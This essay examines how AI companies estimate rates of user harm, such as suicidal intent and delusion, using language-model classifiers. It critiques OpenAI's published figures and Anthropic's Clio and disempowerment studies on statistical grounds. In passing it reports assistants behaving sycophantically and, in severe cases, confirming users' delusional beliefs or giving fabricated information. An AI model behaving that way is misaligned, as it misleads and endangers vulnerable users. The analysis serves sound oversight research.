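# Using language-model classifiers as the only measure of harm to AI users

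## How AI companies count harmful conversations with classifiers

Companies that run AI chat assistants want to know how often conversations with those assistants involve harm, such as a user planning suicide or withdrawing from friends in favour of the assistant. Users send far more messages than any staff could read, so the companies leave most of the reading to classifiers. These are language models that a company has prompted or trained to attach a label, such as "signs of suicidal intent", to a conversation or a single message. The company counts the labels, divides by the number of conversations or users, and publishes the result as an estimate of how common the harm is. The monitored model is the assistant whose conversations the classifier labels, and it often comes from the same company and model family as the classifier.

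OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A report in the newspaper Dawn, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, put the 0.07% at about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. Each 0.15% of that total is 1.2 million people. OpenAI had already used classifiers earlier in 2025, with the MIT Media Lab, to study emotional use of ChatGPT.

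OpenAI also gave shares of messages, which are lower, at 0.01% for psychosis and mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts, while the share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, so the two can't be used to calculate how many such messages a typical user at risk sends. The three user figures can't be added to get a total either, because some users show signs of more than one problem.

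OpenAI disclosed little about how it identifies sensitive conversations. Its staff write detailed guides, called taxonomies, on what these conversations look like, and outside mental health experts review the definitions. An unspecified system then flags conversations. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as the taxonomies, methods and users change. The post does not identify the model that does the flagging or give its prompt, its error rates, the number of conversations it processed, or how labels on messages become a count of users. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses for the same project, but they were judging whether the assistant had answered well, not whether a user was in danger. In a technical addendum to the post, OpenAI described scoring the assistant's answers with "LLM-based grading models". It probably used a similar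 method to produce the prevalence figures, though it has not said so explicitly.

Many other safety numbers that OpenAI publishes do not measure prevalence. The safety documentation for its GPT-5.1 model separates "online measurements", taken from live use, from offline evaluations, which use long and difficult test conversations close to a worst case. Only the online measurements can help show how many users are in trouble. A score of 92% on an offline evaluation applies to hard cases that OpenAI selected.

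### The Clio pipeline

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published almost all of its own pipeline, including the prompts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that analyses large numbers of Claude conversations without analysts reading them. Anthropic still uses the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic built it to discover what people use Claude for, and counting harm is only one of its uses, but any such count has to go through some form of the same steps.

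The first step is to sample conversations. Tamkin and colleagues sampled from the consumer product, Claude.ai, and excluded business customers. For some analyses they drew conversations at random, so a chat of two turns was as likely to be selected as a chat of two hundred. For others they drew individual replies by Claude and included the conversation around each one, which makes long conversations more likely to be selected. This choice alone can change the measured rate of harm. If users in distress tend to have long conversations, sampling by reply will produce a higher share of conversations with distressed users from the same traffic.

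The next step, screening, is optional. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku, in 2024) answers one yes-or-no question about each transcript. Before the 2024 US elections, for instance, the question was whether the conversation related to US politics or voting, even loosely. Conversations that get a "no" are excluded from every later step, including any relevant ones the model missed.

The system then records the answers to a fixed set of questions about each remaining conversation. Tamkin and colleagues call these answers facets. A simple program can supply some of them, such as the number of turns, and a language model supplies the rest, such as the topic, the language or how worrying the conversation is. This language model is the classifier that matters for counting harm.

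The software then groups the open-ended answers. It converts each one-line summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means gathers neighbouring summaries into clusters. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 summaries from inside a cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description for the cluster. The system discards clusters with too few users, and Claude then removes descriptions that contain private details. The analyst receives a list of named clusters with their sizes. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the filters for small clusters and private details, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent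 per conversation, which partly explains the method's appeal.

The prompt behind a label can be very short. To find worrying conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had the model rate "how concerning or potentially harmful" each one was "from a safety perspective", on a scale with one example per step:

| Score | Meaning | Example given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not concerning | A friendly chat about books or films |
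| 2 | Slightly concerning, probably harmless | A heated but civil political debate |
| 3 | Moderately concerning | A controversial topic that could escalate |
| 4 | Very concerning, probably needs review | Possible self-harm or harmful ideation |
| 5 | Extremely concerning, needs immediate review | Explicit threats of violence, or illegal activities |

The model has to reply with a single number. The template supplies the opening words of the reply, leaving only the number to fill in, and there is no option for "cannot tell". Possible self-harm scores a 4 and illegal activity a 5, so the scale ranks conversations by how urgently a safety team should look at them, not by how badly the user is doing. Counting users at risk would require writing a different question or picking a cut-off, and the count would depend on that choice.

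Anthropic has since become more explicit about which outputs can support a count, in guidance it published in August 2026 for three outside research groups that had used the tool (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial, and the clusters will overstate how often problems occur. The prompts used to name the clusters also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation under it. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to estimate prevalence and recommends categorical classifiers instead, which are questions with a fixed list of answers that the software tallies. A prevalence figure then depends on the sampling, screening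 and labelling, and the clusters only illustrate what each category contains.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. One classifier selected the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier flagged Claude as sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user excessively, in 9% of these conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Errors by the first classifier change which conversations the 9% is calculated from. In another study, on conversations that might weaken users' own judgement, Anthropic estimated that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, according to The Decoder.

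OpenAI's later publications have been less informative on this point. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and mentioned new evaluation methods, but contained no new prevalence figures. OpenAI did estimate rates of disallowed content for its GPT-5.5 model on data resembling live traffic, but these are rates of bad answers by the assistant and don't show how many users are unwell.

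### Recall, precision and prevalence

A classifier can miss a harmful conversation or flag a harmless one. Tamkin and colleagues found apparent examples of both errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers judged these errors against Claude's own concern score, which they treated as the truth. Four ratios describe such errors, and an invented example with 1,000 conversations can define them.

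| | Harm present | Harm absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that contain the harm, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It can also be measured per message or per user. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, 80 of 98, or about 82%.

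A company that runs a classifier and does nothing else sees only the right-hand column. It knows that 98 conversations in 1,000 carry a flag, which is 9.8%. In this example that happens to lie close to the true 10%, but only because the 20 missed cases and the 18 false alarms nearly cancel out. The general relation is

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

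The company knows the share of conversations the classifier flags, but that share depends on three unknowns: the prevalence of harmful conversations, the classifier's recall, and its false positive rate. The company therefore cannot calculate the prevalence without getting the recall and false positive rate from another source.

OpenAI acknowledged part of this in a footnote to its October post, where it said that precision trades off against recall and that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The comparison is fair, since 0.07% is 7 in 10,000. But OpenAI didn't give figures for precision or recall in the footnote, and the post doesn't make clear whether 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users or an estimate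 that OpenAI had already corrected for error.

### Three degrees of checking

People have to read conversations to fill in the missing cells of such a table, but the companies have reasons to avoid human review. Tamkin and colleagues cite the sensitive personal and business information that users type in, and the strain that repetitive and sometimes distressing material puts on reviewers. Volume is another obstacle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI assigned to read ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing content.

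The volume of conversations makes it impractical to read them all, but it is less of a reason not to read a random thousand. Some staff already read conversations for purposes other than measurement. At OpenAI, trained reviewers see some flagged cases of possible serious self-harm by teenagers, and the company may then notify the parents. Such reviews could in principle measure the classifier's precision, since reviewers learn which flags were right, but they can't measure its recall, because nobody reads the conversations it did not flag.

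Published figures differ in how far anyone has compared the classifier's labels with outside evidence. OpenAI's October prevalence figures are at one extreme, because OpenAI published no results from any such comparison. It may well have tested its system internally, since it is hard to see how it could balance precision against recall without some cases of known status.

More often, researchers check the classifier once, against a validation set of cases that people have labelled. For the concern score, Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 200 conversations by hand, half of them random and half already flagged as potentially harmful, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 between their scores and Claude's. This shows strong agreement on which conversations are worse than others, but it does not give the classifier's recall or false positive rate, and a set in which half the cases were already flagged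 does not represent ordinary traffic. Anthropic now cautions that the 2024 paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that its accuracy figures should not be cited in support of them. In the guidance study, Anthropic verified a small subset of the labels by hand, but it used conversations shared through the feedback button, and the people who press that button are not a random sample of users.

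The most demanding way to check a classifier is to have people label a new random sample of the measured conversations each time the company produces a figure. The sample includes conversations the classifier didn't flag, and the labels are used to estimate and correct the classifier's errors. Neither OpenAI's October post nor Anthropic's guidance study reports a check like this.

Most published studies use a classifier that was checked once. A classifier is still unchecked if nobody has compared its labels on the measured data with human judgement or other outside evidence, so "unchecked" usually describes the production figure rather than the method's whole history. An earlier check is useful only to the extent that the validation set resembles the live data. Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare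 the answers with the text. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and Anthropic reported that some questions that had performed well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. It added that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

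## False positives when the harm is rare

The formula for the flagged share, called the measured rate from here on, adds the flags on harmful conversations to those on harmless ones:

measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the prevalence was 10%, and misses and false positives nearly cancelled out. Suicidal planning and psychosis are far rarer. As prevalence falls, so does the number of true positives, but the number of false positives stays almost the same because the number of harmless conversations barely changes.

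Suppose a company runs a classifier on one million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) contain the harm. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it is wrong about only one harmless conversation in a thousand. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and precision is 47%. The same classifier gives very different results at other levels of prevalence:

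| True prevalence | True flags per million | False flags per million | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 | 9.09% | 99% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 1.00% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 8% |

In the last row the measured rate is about eleven times the true one. It would still be 0.1% if the harm disappeared entirely.

Missed cases affect the measured rate less than false positives do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, halving the recall to 45% lowers the measured rate from 0.19% to 0.145%, while doubling the false positive rate to 0.2% raises it to 0.29%. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a Pinterest paper that states the same formula, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that the relative error from false positives grows without limit as a harm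 gets rarer, whereas missed cases can lower the estimate by at most 100%. Low recall can still badly understate the harm. If a classifier finds one harmful case in ten and has no false positives, its estimate is 90% too low, so the true rate is ten times the published one.

Misses can also outnumber false positives. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so its measured rate of zero gave no information about how many defects there were. The judging model had often recorded such defects in its notes, but the check did not use them and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule.

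### False flags in practice

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label passages about AI in the annual reports of UK listed companies. One label, "harm", was meant for specific past incidents that AI had caused. To validate the labels, a human annotator checked 474 passages, and every disagreement with the classifier was then reviewed. None of the passages described a real incident, so all 40 that the classifier had tagged as harm were false positives.

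This sample contained no true cases of harm, so the measured rate of 8.4% was entirely due to false positives. The classifier did much better on "risk", a more common label that applied to 101 of the passages, where its precision was 82%. Without any true cases, the sample can't be used to measure the classifier's recall for harm.

After this result, Jaworski and Sutton read every passage tagged as harm in their full collection of 9,821 reports. There were nine, from seven reports. Only five of the passages described real incidents, which cut the count of reports with harm from seven to four. The full run tagged fewer passages than the validation run on 30 reports, so the classifier or its settings had probably changed between the two runs.

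A test on live conversations showed a milder version of the same problem. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of them from Slingshot AI, had blinded clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with the company's mental health chatbot, Ash (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026). The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language-model judge had flagged all six, along with five others. Five errors in the other 594 conversations is a false positive rate of only 0.84%, but it raised the measured rate of harm to 1.8%, when the true rate was 1.0%. For a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%, the same false positive rate would produce more than eight false flags for every true one.

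The measured rate also depended on how many times the judge had to flag a conversation for it to count. Stamatis and colleagues ran the judge four times on each conversation. Half of the collection that the 600 came from consisted of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. The judge flagged 576 of these 10,000 at least once (5.8%), but only 258 at least three times (2.6%).

When a classifier flags few messages, researchers can read them all. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), two researchers re-read every message that a language model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags and 82 of 133 violent ones, and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. This check removes false positives but does not find messages the model missed. The share confirmed would probably be lower in ordinary traffic,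 where far fewer messages express such thoughts.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the two error rates are known, solving the formula for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

In the million-conversation example, the corrected estimate is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. The subtraction in the numerator removes the false flags, and the division scales the result up to account for missed cases.

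With real data, the error rates are estimates too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the correction to HIV tests of pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of the 225 women (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 true infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. One more or one fewer false positive among them would have changed the corrected prevalence considerably.

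The correction gives a negative prevalence when the measured rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, named this as one of the correction's two main problems. The other is that people often treat the error rates as exactly known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to labels from GPT-5.4, whose false positive rate was 3.2%, and set the estimate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below that. A classifier with this error rate would be no use for measuring a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

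Edwards and colleagues also stress that the error rates have to hold for the population under study. This is a serious problem for classifiers because a validation set usually has a far higher share of harmful cases than live traffic, and its harmless cases are different. *HateDay* (2024) tested publicly available hate speech detection models on 240,000 annotated tweets drawn at random from a single day. The models performed much worse on these tweets than on standard academic datasets, partly because they had trouble telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones.

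Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates when no validation data exist. The table below does this for a measured rate of 0.15%, which matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table is only an illustration, because its error rates are assumed and it treats 0.15% as the raw share of users flagged, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

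| Assumed false positive rate | True rate if recall is 90% | True rate if recall is 50% | True rate if recall is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 0.30% | 0.75% |
| 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The implied true rates differ by a factor of almost 70. Among 800 million weekly users, they correspond to between about 90,000 and 6 million people.

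The table stops at 0.14% because a false positive rate above 0.15% would have produced a measured rate above 0.15%. So if 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, OpenAI's system must have a far lower false positive rate than the judge Slingshot AI tested. This is plausible, since people use ChatGPT for many things unrelated to distress, and a classifier can easily dismiss a request to fix a spreadsheet. Ash users come to talk about their mental health, so even their harmless conversations can resemble a crisis. But the second and last rows differ by nine errors per 10,000 harmless users, and OpenAI has published no test that could distinguish between them.

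Counting users instead of conversations makes false positives more of a problem. If one flag in a week is enough to count a user, each additional conversation adds another chance of a false alarm. Someone with 20 harmless conversations a week, each with a 0.01% chance of a false flag, has about a 0.2% chance of being counted by mistake, which is more than 0.15%. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they may cluster in a few people, such as novelists writing about suicide, in which case fewer users would be falsely flagged. People outside OpenAI can't tell how much this matters without knowing its counting rule.

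### What a confidence interval leaves out

Published rates often come with very narrow confidence intervals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations and is the source of Anthropic's figure that 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. It also found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

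This interval describes how much the result would vary if Sharma and colleagues drew another random sample and ran the same classifier on it. The classifier would make the same kinds of mistakes on the new sample, so the interval doesn't account for them. A false positive rate of 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 harmless conversations, would raise the estimate by more than the interval's width.

Sharma and colleagues did little to validate this classifier because positive examples were so scarce. They adjusted the prompt until its output matched their judgement on a handful of cases. They then argued that its false positive rate must be low, since otherwise they would have found many spurious detections while searching a larger dataset for those cases. This is good evidence that the classifier doesn't flag many harmless conversations, but it can't exclude one false flag per 4,000 conversations,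 which would account for about half of the 0.048%.

Sharma and colleagues also considered 0.048% a likely lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases. But the figure is a lower bound only if missed cases outnumber false flags, and they did not estimate either number.

A proper interval has to include the uncertainty about the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived one for language-model judges. In simplified form, the variance of the corrected rate is

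[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²,

where m is the measured rate, p the corrected rate, f the false positive rate and r the recall. The classifier labels n conversations, and people label n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful ones to estimate its errors. A larger n shrinks only the term with m. Even with unlimited conversations, the terms that depend on human labels remain.

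For rare harms, p is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, and reducing that uncertainty takes many harmless examples. If the true false positive rate is 0.1%, people would have to label about 100,000 harmless conversations to estimate it to within 0.02 percentage points. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues' main validation set, which they used for their severity ratings, had 50 conversations.

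There is a cheaper way, as long as someone may read flagged conversations from the live data. The correction can also take the form

true rate = measured rate × precision / recall.

Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen flags is enough to estimate precision fairly well, without searching through harmless conversations for rare false alarms. Estimating recall still requires other data.

### Screening before labelling

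Companies can also lower the false positive rate by having a cheap model screen the conversations first, as in Clio. A conversation is then counted only if both the screener and the classifier flag it, so the count may also miss more harmful conversations.

Suppose that in the million-conversation example a screener lets through 95% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and that the two models' errors are independent. True flags fall from 900 to 855 and false flags from 999 to about 50. The measured rate is then 0.09%, slightly below the true 0.1%. But independence is an optimistic assumption. Both models may well mistake a short story about suicide for a harmful conversation, and if every false alarm is of this kind, the screener removes none of them and only adds misses.

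In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They looked for eight risky behaviours in AI responses, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging the user to replace human relationships. On human-labelled responses, a language-model judge working alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. When a simple statistical model screened the responses first, precision rose to 0.86 and recall fell to 0.76. Precision would have risen much more if the screener's and judge's errors were independent. The test set also contained a far higher share of positive cases than ordinary traffic does. On WildChat, the screener cut calls to the judge by 97%.

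Sharma and colleagues also used screening. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations, about 7%, and only those went to the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Screening limits how many false positives Opus can produce, but the number could still be large. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it received as having severe potential for reality distortion, that alone would produce about 1,100 flags, roughly as many as the published rate of 1 in 1,300 implies. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screener also discarded about 12% of those in which the full classifiers flagged a moderate or severe problem of any kind. The 12% doesn't include cases that both stages missed, because the full classifiers supplied the reference labels.

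### When an order of magnitude is enough

A company could reply that nobody should read such figures so precisely. OpenAI wrote that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not high-precision estimates. On this view, it is enough to know that the problem affects roughly one user in a thousand, rather than one in ten or one in a million.

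This is a reasonable position. The true rate equals the measured rate times precision divided by recall, so the measured rate is right to within a factor of ten whenever precision and recall are both at least 10%. Most usable classifiers probably meet that standard on test sets, but this is less certain on live data. The classifier in the table at the start of this section has a precision of only 8% when the harm affects one conversation in 10,000. Precision is easy to check. If people read 50 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find 15 real cases, precision is very likely above 10%, and the true rate is then at least a tenth of the published one.

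A rough estimate is therefore enough for some decisions. If a company with hundreds of millions of users reads a few dozen flags and confirms a good share of them, it knows that many of its users are in trouble and that it needs a way to direct them to help. Whether the number is 300,000 or 3 million makes little difference to that decision. But if nobody reads any of the flags, even the order of magnitude is an assumption. All 40 harm flags in Jaworski and Sutton's validation were false, so allowing for a tenfold error would not have made that estimate usable.

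The reply also fails when people compare the figures. OpenAI's estimates for psychosis or mania (0.07%) and for suicidal planning (0.15%) differ by a factor of about two, and modest differences in false positive rates could produce that gap or hide a larger one. Comparisons between companies with different classifiers have the same problem. False positives also distort claims of progress, even when error rates stay constant, and they often change. If a company halved the true rate in the million-conversation example from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall only from 0.19% to 0.145%, a reduction of 24% instead of 50%.

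## What agreement with human raters does and does not show

The usual defence of a published rate is that the classifier agrees with people. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The classifier's labels agree with human labels on a validation set.
2. The human labels are right.
3. The validation set resembles the conversations that the company wants to measure.
4. A classifier that agrees this well with people also gives a roughly correct prevalence.

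If all four hold, the published rate is roughly correct. Researchers seldom argue for more than the agreement itself, and many do not check even that. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 ignored validation, and most of the others reported only simple performance scores.

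A classifier that agrees well with human raters can still give a wrong estimate of prevalence, even when the raters' labels are perfect. Suppose three classifiers each agree with the human labels on 92.5% of a validation set in which half the cases are harmful. A company then runs them on traffic where the true prevalence is 0.1%.

| Recall | False positive rate | Agreement on the validation set | Measured rate in traffic |
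|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 5.1% |
| 86% | 1% | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.085% |

The measured rates differ by a factor of 60. In this validation set, agreement weights errors on harmful and harmless cases equally, but harmless cases outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1 in the traffic.

### The disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?*, is a good test case for the argument because they published their prompts and described their validation in detail. They wanted to know how often a conversation with Claude could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment and mostly measured the potential for it, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

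The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from the week of 12 to 19 December 2025. After the screening step, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover the distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four cover conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to Claude.

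The 1 in 1,300 figure comes from the scale for beliefs, which Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion potential. The rates below come from Anthropic's published summary of the study.

| Level | What the assistant does | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass | About 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information | About 1 in 245 |
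| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information | About 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |

Severe distortion of value judgements was rarer, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe distortion of actions rarer still, at 1 in 6,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues assumed a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and calculated that about 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential.

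To validate Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person's rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. In the main text, Sharma and colleagues cite the within-one-level result as evidence of high agreement.

### Why "within one level" says little about severe cases

Opus matched the labeller on 260 of the 350 ratings, was off by one level on 77 and was off by two or three levels on 13. Counting the 77 as agreement makes sense for checking whether Opus can broadly tell worrying conversations from harmless ones. But the 0.076% counts only conversations rated severe, the top level, so a one-level error between moderate and severe changes whether a conversation is counted. If Opus rated every moderate conversation as severe and made no other mistakes, it would still score 100% when one-level errors count as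 agreement.

High agreement is also easy to reach when ratings up to one level apart count as agreeing. On a four-level scale, 10 of the 16 possible pairs of ratings meet that standard, so two raters who picked levels at random would agree 62.5% of the time. A rater who answered "mild" every time would agree on every conversation except the severe ones.

Even if equally likely in both directions, one-level errors would inflate the count of severe cases, because moderate conversations are about five times as common as severe ones. Suppose the measured rates are correct, so a million conversations include about 4,080 moderate and 770 severe cases. If Opus rated 10% of the moderate cases one level too high and 10% of the severe cases one level too low, it would add 408 severe cases and miss 77, raising the count to about 1,100, which is 43% too high. In the validation, 22% of all ratings were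 off by one level, but Sharma and colleagues did not say how many of those were too high.

The paper reports agreement for each of the seven scales, but not for each level of severity. The most useful number for judging the prevalence figure would be the share of conversations Opus rated severe that the labeller also rated severe, but the paper does not report it.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with Opus, it gave the same rating as the labeller slightly more often (76%) but came within one level less often (90%). They chose Opus for its higher within-one-level score, which is sensible for a general picture of severity because large errors are worse than small ones. But neither score shows which model is better for counting severe cases.

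### What 50 conversations can rule out

Even a perfect result on 50 conversations would leave the false positive rate very uncertain. If all 50 were harmless and Opus rated none of them severe, the result would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any false positive rate up to about 6%. A classifier that wrongly flags 6% of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 50 of them about 5% of the time (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n cases leaves an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate.

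Only the 110,233 conversations that passed the screener, or 7.4% of the total, went to Opus. If 6% of those were false positives, there would be about 6,600, or 0.44% of all conversations. The reported rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so this upper limit on false positives is nearly six times the figure that the validation is meant to support.

The real validation set is weaker than this imagined one. Sharma and colleagues included extra conversations that an earlier version of the classifiers had rated severe, because a random 50 would have contained almost none. Testing whether Opus recognises severe cases required this, but it left fewer harmless ones. With 25 harmless cases and no errors, the upper limit would be about 12% of the screened conversations, or 0.9% of all traffic.

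Opus produced only about 1,140 flags in total, so it cannot have produced 6,600 false ones. The measured rate is itself an upper limit on false positives, and a tighter one than the validation provides. The harmless cases in the validation set therefore add no information beyond the measured rate, and cannot exclude the possibility that most of the flags are false. The validation would need about 290 harmless conversations without an error to bring its limit down to the measured rate, and about 2,900 to bring it down to a tenth of that. These would all have to be conversations that had passed the screener.

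Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to look for signs that users had acted on a false belief. They argued from its small number of detections that its false positive rate was low. The same argument can be tried on Opus's severe ratings. Opus rated only 0.076% of conversations severe, so it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless conversation in 1,300, a very low false positive rate by most standards.

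A low flag rate limits the number of false flags but not their share of all flags, because the harm is rare too. If the true rate were 0.01%, a false positive rate of about 0.067% would be enough to produce the reported figure, and anyone scanning the data would see just as few detections.

The finding that severe cases are rare is much better supported than the figure of 1 in 1,300. The true rate can't exceed the measured rate divided by recall, so if Opus and the screener together catch at least half of the severe cases, the true rate is at most about 0.15%.

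There is also some evidence that many of the flags are real. The study describes groups of conversations rated severe in which Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or were being stalked by intelligence agencies. These descriptions are specific and fit the definition well. But Opus wrote the underlying summaries after it had already rated the conversations severe, and Sharma and colleagues noticed some apparent contradictions between the ratings and the summaries. The descriptions make it unlikely that all the flags are false, but they don't show how many are correct.

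### Rated conversations and ordinary traffic

The 50 validation conversations and those checked by hand in the guidance study all came from users who had pressed a feedback button. Anthropic acknowledges that people are more likely to rate conversations they find especially helpful or bad.

The screener excluded 78% of a sample of 5,000 rated conversations, compared with 93% of ordinary traffic. It therefore classed rated conversations as relevant about three times as often (22% versus 7%).

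It is hard to say which way this biases the validation. If rated conversations include a larger share of emotional but harmless exchanges, which are easy to mistake for harmful ones, Opus may produce fewer false positives on ordinary traffic than on the validation set. But severe cases are a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, so each flag there is less likely to be right even if error rates stay the same.

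The selection also makes it hard to estimate how many severe cases Opus misses. Sharma and colleagues chose the 50 conversations by the severity their initial classifiers had predicted. A severe conversation that those classifiers had rated "none" would have had little chance of selection, because a very large number of conversations received that rating. If Opus tends to overlook the same kinds of cases, the validation would hardly show it. The set was limited to English, so it provides no evidence about other languages.

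Sharma and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that their classifiers sometimes misclassify conversations and that rates may be quite different for other companies' assistants. They also found that a related Opus-based grader, used to judge whether Claude's answers encouraged disempowerment, sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them. With these caveats, 0.076% is a reasonable first estimate of how often Opus flags a severe problem. It is less suitable as the basis for a figure such as 76,000 conversations a day, which has the same two-digit precision but is presented without the caveats.

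### Whether the human labels are right

An agreement score is calculated as if the human labels were correct. If only one person labelled the data, we can't tell how often a second person would have chosen a different level, and boundaries such as the one between a "questionable" and a "delusional" belief depend heavily on judgement.

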